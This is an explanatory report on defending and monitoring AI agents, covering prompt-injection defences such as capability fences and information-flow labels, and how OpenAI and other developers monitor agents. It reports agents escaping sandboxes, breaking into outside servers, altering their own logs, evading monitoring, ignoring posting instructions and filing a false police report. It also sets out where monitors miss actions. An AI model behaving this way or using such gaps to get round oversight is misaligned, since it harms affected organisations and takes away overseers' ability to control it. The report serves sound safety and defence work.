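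Calculating the exact worst case requires considering every combination of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each additional event. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use an approximation that tracks only single events and pairs. They prove that the approximation never gives a lower risk than the exact calculation, so it can cause unnecessary refusals but no additional missed violations. It took an average of 0.2 seconds on one collection of agent runs and 0.3 seconds on another.

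With a risk limit of 50%, the approximation blocked every action in the first collection whose exact worst-case risk was too high. The method that assumes independence and the method that rounds each judgement each blocked only 70% of those actions. The researchers generated the error rates for these tests at random and used only runs small enough for the exact calculation. The tests therefore show that the approximation is accurate, but they don't show that it prevents real leaks.

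The bound also depends on assumptions about the tools, most importantly that an attacker can't influence when they fail. This is plausible when failures are accidental, but hard to defend for a judge that reads text from an attacker, because its error rate on ordinary text is a poor guide to its error rate on text written to mislead it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that the assumption could be justified if the tool receives only trusted inputs or if its training has made it robust, but they leave whether either condition holds outside the scope of their paper.

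Engineers must also know what each tool does to the data, and they can't specify this in advance for a script that the agent writes during the run. They also need a policy, such as "no sensitive file may leave the company". The method can handle uncertainty about whether a file is sensitive, but it can't supply a rule for a kind of harm that nobody anticipated.

Over long runs, the bound can become too high to be useful. If an agent combines fifty files, each with a 2% probability of being sensitive, the highest possible risk is 100%, and the monitor has to block the transfer under any limit below that. Engineers can lower the bound if they know how the errors are related, but often they don't. When the calculation becomes too slow, the monitor could ask the user for approval instead, though Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that users may tire of too many requests.

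## Deciding by the origin of data and the authority granted

A monitor that interprets actions will sometimes interpret them wrongly. Some designs avoid this by basing decisions only on facts that ordinary software can record exactly, namely which rights the agent holds and where the data in a request came from. These facts don't show whether an action is a good idea, but a small program can look them up without interpreting any text.

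### Rights the agent has to hold

Programs on seL4 need an unforgeable token, called a capability, for every operation on an object. Capabilities can also limit what an agent does. A program can start with a capability, get one by creating the object, or receive one from a program that already has it.

Suppose an agent has to summarise a mailbox. A program outside the agent's environment keeps the password and gives the agent a capability that only allows reading. The agent then can't send mail, whatever instructions an attacker puts in a message, because it has no capability for sending. Nobody has to write a rule against sending or remember to check it. The outside program can also cancel the capability when the task ends, whereas a password that the agent had read might remain in its notes.

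This works only if the remaining rights are narrow. An agent with a shell on the machine where the password is stored may find another way to send mail. Many tasks also require the agent both to read messages from strangers and to contact the outside world, but a monitor can still prevent it from holding both rights at the same time.

### A monitor that revokes rights

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines a monitor as a starting state μ₀ and two functions:

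decide(μ, t, args) = (r, μ′)

next(μ, ℓ) = μ″

The decision function takes the monitor's current state μ, the requested tool t and its arguments. It returns a response r, either Allowed or Denied, and a new state. The update function changes the state after a step ℓ that isn't a tool call, such as reading an email.

In Dongol's capability monitor, the state is the set C of tools that the agent may currently use. The decision function returns Allowed if t is in C and Denied otherwise, and leaves C unchanged. The update function works as follows:

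- After a trusted input, such as a message from the user, it adds any tools which that input grants.
- After an untrusted read, it removes a fixed set R of tools. Dongol calls this removal a fence.
- After any other step, it leaves C as it was.

In Dongol's example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The agent first looks up her account number. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's server, with the account number in the URL. At the start, C = {Inbox, Fetch} and R = {Fetch}.

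| Step | C before | Response | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the account number (trusted) | Inbox, Fetch | none needed | Inbox, Fetch |
| Read the email (untrusted) | Inbox, Fetch | Allowed | Inbox |
| Fetch the attacker's page (injected) | Inbox | Denied | Inbox |
| Write the summary | Inbox | none needed | Inbox |

The monitor blocked the leak without examining the email or the web address. The fence didn't interfere with Alice's task because summarising an email doesn't require Fetch. If she had asked the agent to reply to the email, a fence around the sending tool would have made that impossible.

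User approval can restore a revoked right, but its safety depends on what the user approves. If Alice approves the next use of the sending tool, an injected call can use that approval to send her private data. Approving one exact message allows only that message to be sent.

### What the proofs cover

Dongol judges an agent by comparing it with a reference agent. Both follow the same plan under the same monitor, but the reference agent's model never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is "relatively secure" if, whenever an attacker can tell two secrets apart by observing it, someone observing the reference agent could also tell them apart, possibly after sending that agent a different email.

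Suppose Alice lets her agent send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An injected instruction to send the calendar is acceptable under this definition, because the attacker could have obtained the calendar with a genuine meeting request. But it would be unacceptable for an injected instruction to make the agent include a password reset code, because the reference agent never sends the code.

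The main theorem states that every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, the fence revokes every tool an injected instruction could call, and those tools are never granted again. It holds for every model in which each injected instruction triggers a single call at a moment fixed in advance. The attacker may observe the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing.

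Dongol formalised the theory in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The formalisation has about 31,600 lines and includes verdicts on 25 small example agents. Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs. Isabelle checks these proofs as strictly as it would check human-written ones, but people still have to judge whether the definitions match real agents.

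The theory assumes complete mediation. It also requires a trusted planner to fix the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, which excludes agents like Codex, whose model chooses each call after receiving the previous result. Tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, are excluded too. The theory covers only leaks, so an injection that deletes files without revealing anything doesn't count as a failure.

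### Labels that travel with the data

Revoking a tool stops harmless uses along with harmful ones. Information-flow labels allow finer decisions by recording where each piece of data came from and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists the people who may read it.

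Data derived from several sources takes the stricter label. If z comes from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y),

where ⊔ stands for the combination. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read x, and Ben, Carla and Dan may read y, then only Ben and Carla may read z.

The monitor checks the labels at each tool call. One basic policy permits a consequential action only if both the decision to take it and the action's arguments are trusted. Another permits sending data only if every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.

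Labels alone would make an ordinary agent nearly useless. Its model reads everything in one prompt, so once it has read a web page, all its later output counts as untrusted. FIDES and CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, therefore build on the programmer Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to split the work between two models. One model plans the task and normally doesn't read untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

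### An email address from a web page

Suppose a user asks an agent to find Ben's email address on a conference website and send him a draft contract. An attacker has replaced Ben's address on the page with their own and added an instruction to send the salary list as well.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL handles such tasks. The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program:

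1. Read the conference page and store it as `page`.
2. Ask the quarantined model to extract Ben's email address from `page` and store it as `address`.
3. Send the contract to `address`.

An interpreter runs this program and records the sources and permitted readers of every value. (CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they describe data rather than grant rights.) The instruction about the salary list has no effect, because no step in the program carries it out. But the attacker can still change the value of `address`. Before step 3, the interpreter calls a policy function, which finds that the address came from a web page and blocks the step.

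In FIDES, the planning model chooses one call at a time. Whenever a result has a stricter label than the model's current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name.

| Call | What the planning model receives | Label of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conference page | the name of variable 1 | untrusted, public |
| Have the quarantined model find Ben's address in variable 1 | the name of variable 2 | untrusted, public |
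| Email the contract to variable 2 | a refusal, because the recipient is untrusted | none |

The planning model could also open variable 1 and read the page itself. Its context would then become untrusted, and the monitor would block its later consequential actions.

Both systems would refuse the email even if the address on the page were correct, because they check only where the address came from. The agent could send the contract if the user typed in Ben's address or it came from a trusted address book. The company could choose a looser policy that allows untrusted recipients for public documents. An attacker could then redirect a conference programme but not the contract.

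### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks fell for 152 attacks. FIDES without policy checks fell for 21, and with them for none, after the researchers had excluded three cases in which they thought the benchmark wrongly counted a success. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, with policies | FIDES, with policies |
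|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data restored some of the performance lost to the policies, except in travel, where the policies blocked little and GPT-4o handled the variables poorly. Using OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised FIDES's travel result to 68%.

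The absence of successful attacks in this test depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, but an operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance. Task performance was worse in later reruns. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which adapted CaMeL's published code, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The paper's own system completed 59. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, it completed 49. At least 17 of the other 48 tasks failed because the policies blocked the plan, although there was no attacker.

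CaMeL's policies provide much of its protection. When *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded with one of the models. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

AgentDojo has also become a weak test of defences. *APPA* (2026) leaves it out partly because frontier models now resist its standard attacks without any defence. A label-based guarantee doesn't rely on that resistance, which a new attack might overcome.

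Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that such comparisons understate the benefit of labels. They assume that the unprotected agent may act freely, whereas real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions. With labels, the agent needs to ask only when a call fails the policy. Kolluri and colleagues also built PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES whose planning model is told the policies and can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed without any approval was:

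- 24.3% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action,
- 35.5% for the same agent with labels,
- 50.1% for FIDES,
- 59.1% for PRUDENTIA.

### Labels that spread

Combining data can only make labels stricter, so over a long task more data becomes untrusted or restricted to a few readers. Researchers call this label creep. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated systems of agents that differed in size, composition and connections. Some designs lost less usefulness than others, but design alone could not fully prevent the loss.

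*AgentKernel* (2026) compares using one label for a whole session with using a label for each item in an agent's memory. A session label never misses untrusted data, but it soon makes the agent impractical to use. Item labels keep the agent usable, but an attacker could write text that obscures where an item came from, which might make its label too lenient.

The other remedy is to relax labels deliberately. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes two established ways to do so. Declassification permits the release of particular secrets, and endorsement lets someone treat particular untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions, but if the user overlooks an attacker's instruction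 in the email, that instruction becomes trusted too.

FIDES can also relax a label based on how much information the data could carry. If the quarantined model can answer only yes or no, an attacker can influence one bit but can't use it to pass along an instruction, so a policy may let the planning model act on the answer. Influencing that answer can still do a lot of harm if the question is whether a supplier's invoice is correct.

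### When a model rewrites the data

A monitor that looks for copied text, as Kairos does for secrets, misses text that a model has summarised, translated or encoded. Label systems avoid this problem because they don't need to recognise the text. In *SPA* (2026), whatever the quarantined model writes takes the combined label of everything it received, so rewriting can't turn untrusted data into trusted data.

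This rule also labels output that the untrusted input did not influence. Some newer systems therefore estimate which inputs influenced an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels on one agent, with a miss rate of 3.9% of episodes. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives each label a confidence score between 0 and 1. Such estimates make agents more useful, but they bring back the fallible judgement that labels were meant to avoid.

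The origin of data can also get lost when one agent passes it to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but without data policies. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never obeyed it, but included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and added the email to its plan.

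Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with separate channels. Attacks through the gap rarely succeeded in their tests, but they show that protecting each agent separately does not protect the whole system.

A secret can leak even when every label is correct. In one of Dongol's examples, a plan sends the number 1 or 0 depending on an answer derived from private notes. Both numbers are public, so the call passes, but the choice reveals something about the notes. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks. Because information flow isn't a safety property, preventing them would take a rule about as strict as "no Send after FileRead". CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values by the conditions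 they depend on. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), it was the only defence tested that stopped every attack based on falsified data.

### Who writes the policy

Labels don't remove the need for a policy, but they can make it more general. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the two basic policies on trusted actions and permitted readers are enough for most practical cases. Somebody still has to decide which tools are consequential and which sources to trust. Deciding whether to trust a source can be difficult even for a calendar, because an event's description may come from the user or from an outsider who sent an invitation.

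Some rules apply to the whole task, such as Nikolaou and colleagues' example that every security incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes. A monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce this rule, but CaMeL writes its plan as a program, so software can check every path through the plan before it runs. Their extension, CaMeLoT, performs this check and asks the planning model to repair a plan that fails. In a test, CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, though the researchers had chosen the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. The check covers only the plan, so a ticket could stay open if the tool for closing it didn't work.

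CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model proposes them in a restricted format, and ordinary software rejects any that are malformed or refer to unknown tools. The software can't check whether a well-formed rule expresses what the user wanted.

Some requests give untrusted data authority on purpose. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL's planning model responded by writing a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did. Policy checks blocked the attack, but they can also block the task the user asked for. The paper found that four independently designed systems had trouble with the same few cases, which it regards as a limit of the whole approach.

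### Misuse of authority the agent holds

An agent can also do harm with rights it was granted and data that is correctly labelled. In a banking task observed by Costa and colleagues, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions because they were untrusted. Without opening them, the model judged a transaction suspicious only because the amount was large, and changed the password. This violated no policy because the decision used only trusted data.

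Narrower rights limit the damage from such mistakes. If the agent can only propose a new password, the user can reject it. Kolluri and colleagues concede that labels can replace human approval for defending against attackers, but not for guarding against a model that misunderstands its task.

FIDES and CaMeL also treat the planning model as trusted. If that model pursued its own aims, it could use any tool that the policy allows in a trusted context, and the monitor would have no reason to refuse its requests based on their labels. The model still couldn't do anything that required a capability it lacked.

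## How much of real agent activity is monitored

A monitor protects people only from the agents connected to it. A large AI developer runs agents in training, tests, its employees' daily work and its products, and someone has to connect each one to a monitor. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that reaches a monitor. OpenAI is the best-documented case, because in 2026 it described its internal monitoring several times and let outside researchers examine it.

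Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* that, in March 2026, OpenAI's monitor still reviewed the tool use and reasoning of internal coding agents only after each session had ended. It sent suspicious cases to people.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) explains why the company added a monitor that can intervene. Some employees had been using a new model that could work on its own for very long periods, and it took unwanted actions that the tests before deployment had not revealed. In one case, it was told to post its results only in the company's internal chat but published them on a public website. OpenAI paused access to the model.

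The company concluded that checking actions one at a time was not enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Kaptein and colleagues define policies over whole sequences of actions for the same reason. The new monitor reviews everything the agent has done so far for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether the agent may continue.

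To test this, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran it again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on a machine. The command timed out and had no effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck.

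OpenAI gives no detection rate for this test, and the model may not have repeated its earlier misbehaviour in every run. The company then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. That report depends partly on the monitor, since people may not notice what it misses.

### The system published in October

In July, agents in one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no active monitors for misaligned behaviour in the evaluations where the incident began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the company's disclosures. Making the monitors more accurate would therefore have made no difference there.

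OpenAI then expanded the system and described it on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). It has four layers, numbered from 0, which use more computing power as a case becomes more suspicious. NDTV Profit describes them as follows:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes, the cheap classifiers that read a model's internal activity. OpenAI set them to flag as many possible risks as they can, at the price of false alarms. A random 5% of the activity that they don't flag also goes to the next layer.
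- **Layer 1** is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations.
- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened in the cases the reviewer flagged. It can read the available transcripts and run code in an isolated environment. Security investigators look for incidents that may require intervention, while alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying.
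- **Layer 3** applies to sensitive workloads. It compares the transcripts with network logs and other evidence from outside the conversation, then decides whether to alert a human responder.

The outside evidence matters because an agent may be able to alter its own records. Chetan Arora, a cybersecurity academic at Monash University, told The Indian Express that roughly one in five of the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to alter theirs. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be tamper-proof must therefore also cover the logs it reads.

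Not all traffic passes through every layer, and the rules for alerting people differ too. The table combines the accounts in NDTV Profit and Diario TI:

| Traffic | Activation probes | Model reviewer | When alerts can reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning of frontier models | skipped | receives the traffic directly | at any hour |
| Employees' use of Codex | skipped | receives the traffic directly | alerts switched off |
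| Other monitored workloads | applied | receives what the probes flag and 5% of the rest | office hours |

Traffic that skips the probes reaches the reviewer unfiltered, so the reviewer reads a larger share of it. For the two kinds of traffic that skip the probes, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up context space. OpenAI is moving towards running the reviewer at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how long an action can wait for review.

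The 5% sample is mainly useful for discovering what the probes overlook. Suppose the probes never react to a certain kind of misbehaviour. If it happens once, the chance that the sample includes it is 5%. If it happens n times and the system samples each case independently, the chance of including at least one is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which is about 40% for ten cases and 90% for 45. The reviewer still has to recognise the case once it receives it. OpenAI can also estimate how much the probes miss, since each case the reviewer finds in the sample stands for about twenty in the unflagged traffic. But the sample adds little protection against a single disastrous action.

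According to Diario TI, the October system covers every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also covers all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, claims more broadly that the company monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all.

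OpenAI's customers receive a different version of the monitor, which covers tool use by models above the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It doesn't routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. Where the product supports it, the monitor can pause the conversation, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. Diario TI reports that the monitor can have less context because it complies with promises not to retain customers' data.

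### A replay and a live case

OpenAI has reported detection times for two incidents. For the Hugging Face incident, it replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the new monitors running. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment. In the real incident, the breach of Hugging Face's systems came more than 30 hours after the escape.

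The replay shows that the recorded behaviour contained enough evidence for an early alert. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI had studied this one before it expanded the system. No outside party has published a validation of the result. The replay also can't show how people would have responded. The incident began in evaluations, and under the October rules only alerts from frontier training can reach someone at any hour. If an evaluation alert came at six on a Friday evening and waited until nine on Monday morning, 63 hours would pass, about twice the time the early warning gained.

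Certain critical alerts can pause a workload automatically, which gives some protection against such a delay. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

In the other incident, in September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection to it. The monitors were running. According to NDTV Profit, they flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning of its frontier models while it strengthened their isolation.

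This is better evidence that the monitor works, since nobody knew in advance what the model would do. But it is only one success, and missed detections are much less likely to become known. The monitor also detected the behavior rather than preventing it. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* says the model had contacted an outside chatbot.

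### Eligible, reviewed and stopped in time

A statement that a company monitors its agents can refer to how much of their activity is eligible for monitoring, how much is reviewed, or how much harmful activity is stopped in time. Each of these amounts can be far smaller than the one before it. Activity is eligible if the company's rules send it to the monitor, and reviewed if the monitor actually processes it. A harmful action is stopped in time only if the monitor recognises it and something intervenes before the harm occurs.

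CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, estimated that about 75 to 94% of the internal traffic of OpenAI agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models was eligible for monitoring as of 21 July. Each organisation sent one researcher, who could study internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public received a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The estimate predates the October system, so it doesn't describe current coverage.

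To see what such a figure implies, let c be the share of activity that the monitor reviews and d the share of harmful actions that it recognises among those it reviews. If harmful actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic, the monitor detects the share c · d of them. Suppose that the monitor reviews everything eligible and that d is 95%. Then

0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.71 and 0.94 × 0.95 ≈ 0.89,

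so the monitor would detect about 71 to 89% of harmful actions. Even a monitor that never made a mistake could not detect more than 75 to 94%.

The 95% detection rate is an assumption, since OpenAI's October account gives no numerical rates, and it may be too high. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR examined an incident with Anthropic's model Mythos 5 and found that a monitor flagged only about 50% of the actions when it could not see the model's reasoning, and about 1% when it could. At a detection rate of 50%, the same coverage would give about 38 to 47%.

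The calculation also assumes that the unmonitored traffic is a random part of the whole. If harmful actions are k times as common there as in monitored traffic, the share detected is

c · d / (c + k · (1 − c)).

With d still at 95%, this gives:

| Harmful actions in unmonitored traffic | Detected at 75% coverage | Detected at 94% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| equally common | 71% | 89% |
| twice as common | 57% | 84% |
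| five times as common | 36% | 72% |

Nobody has published a value for k, but the known incidents suggest that it can be well above 1. The Hugging Face incident began in evaluations without active monitors. Diario TI reports that incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations occurred in a part of the traffic that the company reviewed only by sampling, at a rate of 0.2%. Because cybersecurity evaluations ask agents to attack computer systems, an average coverage rate offers especially little reassurance about them.

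Review also has to happen quickly enough. Under the planned 30-minute limit, an action taken just after a check could go unreviewed for half an hour. High-priority alerts typically reach the responsible teams within another 15 minutes. If a person then takes three minutes to open the alert, as in September, up to 48 minutes could pass before anyone starts deciding what to do. That may be fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but not to stop an agent from sending an email or deleting a database, which can take seconds.

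The alternative is to check each action before it runs. METR described a basic monitor of this kind, which pauses an evaluation if a proposed action looks harmful and asks a person to review it. The Indian Express describes four ways such a monitor can still fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or escape detection, or a human reviewer may wrongly approve it. Only an action that never reaches the monitor is a failure of coverage.

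OpenAI runs its monitors alongside training so that training doesn't have to wait for every investigation. It also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a monitor flags the model's behaviour, because a model that loses reward whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping. OpenAI has observed this effect in earlier experiments.

Reviewing agent activity much later is expensive, and any warning to affected organisations comes after the agents have acted. After disclosing that its agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites and other systems, OpenAI began searching 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The search costs more than $500,000 a day, and the company has informed over 100 organisations about potential unauthorised activity.

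### Workloads that agents start

OpenAI has admitted that it did not enforce monitoring on some workloads its agents launched, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*. Counting only the original agents could therefore show full coverage while other agents run unmonitored.

Every workload an agent starts must therefore inherit the monitor. If the first workload has a monitor and every launch passes it on, every later workload has one too. But if each launch independently has a 1% chance of losing the monitor, and nothing restores it, about 10% of workloads at the end of a chain of ten launches are unmonitored, and about 40% at the end of a chain of fifty.

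Some of the designs already described follow this rule within their own boundaries. In Kairos, every process the agent starts stays inside the same virtual machine, and Yu's runtime gives each sub-agent a copy of the gate. A job on another machine lies outside both boundaries, so the service that starts the job has to attach the monitor, and the agent must not be able to change that setting.

OpenAI has since built a control at a point that every model-driven job has to pass. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central service that the company introduced in November for its research infrastructure. It works as follows:

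1. Every research workload that runs a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is acceptably safe.
2. When the job starts, it requests an ID from Control Room.
3. The job sends this ID with every request for model output, and the inference server asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitoring system decides to stop the job, Control Room marks the ID as terminated and the server refuses all further requests.

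OpenAI put the check in the inference server because many teams write research code and change it often, while the server has only a few uniform paths to protect. If Control Room fails, the server refuses every request. The Insider reports that this already applied to frontier research at launch and would extend to other research within days. OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system, since Control Room can't refuse requests that never reach it.

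This comes much closer to complete mediation than a monitor that each team has to connect, but it controls only permission to use a model. A valid ID doesn't show that the monitor assigned to the job recognises harmful behaviour. Refusing further output also doesn't by itself stop a script the agent has already started, because the script may no longer need the model.

A decision to stop a job may not take effect for up to 35 seconds, because the system stores earlier permissions to cope with the number of requests. An agent that makes a tool call every five seconds could make seven more calls in that time. Saltzer and Schroeder warned in 1975 about relying on stored permissions. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

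According to Help Net Security, each kind of workload will also need its own safety case for monitoring, and OpenAI intends to automatically shut down any workload that does not meet this requirement. This would reverse the usual default, under which a job runs unless somebody notices that it lacks a monitor. The quality of the safety cases would then matter a great deal, because showing that activity reaches the monitor takes a test on the running system, not just a documented plan.

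In the meantime, OpenAI has given more specific instructions to Auto-Review, an automated reviewer it requires for all internal Codex use, to check whether monitoring is applied correctly. That should catch some mistakes, but it relies on the reviewer's judgement, whereas a server that refuses requests without a valid ID doesn't have to interpret what the agent is trying to do.

### What other developers have published

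Anthropic described its monitoring in a risk report in August 2026, with data up to 15 July. According to Diario TI, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they monitor. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens in settings it monitors, but it gives no percentages. METR reviewed the report in October and concluded that the risk was low mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not the safeguards. It also found that human review lagged by days.

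Detection can take more than two months. On 18 July, an Anthropic model sent a false report to the police in Philadelphia, and the company discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI has done the same for frontier training and now argues against relying on isolation alone. Removing the connection prevents a class of actions without any monitor having to recognise them, but employees and customers often need agents that can use the internet.

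Google DeepMind published a plan in June that treats its own agents as potential insider threats. The plan proposes measuring monitoring by coverage, detection ability and response time, which would allow the kind of calculation above with real figures. A prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks after they had run, and became the basis for a live monitor of the agent Gemini Spark. DeepMind says most of the flagged events came from misunderstandings or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. It has not specified which parts of the plan are in use, and Diario TI found no published outside review of its system.

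Outsiders may soon learn more about OpenAI's monitoring coverage. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose researchers can get access to its monitoring systems, source code and training data. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they get less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to work against the company during internal use and whether its safeguards would detect them. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from them, but not to remove findings just because they are unfavourable.
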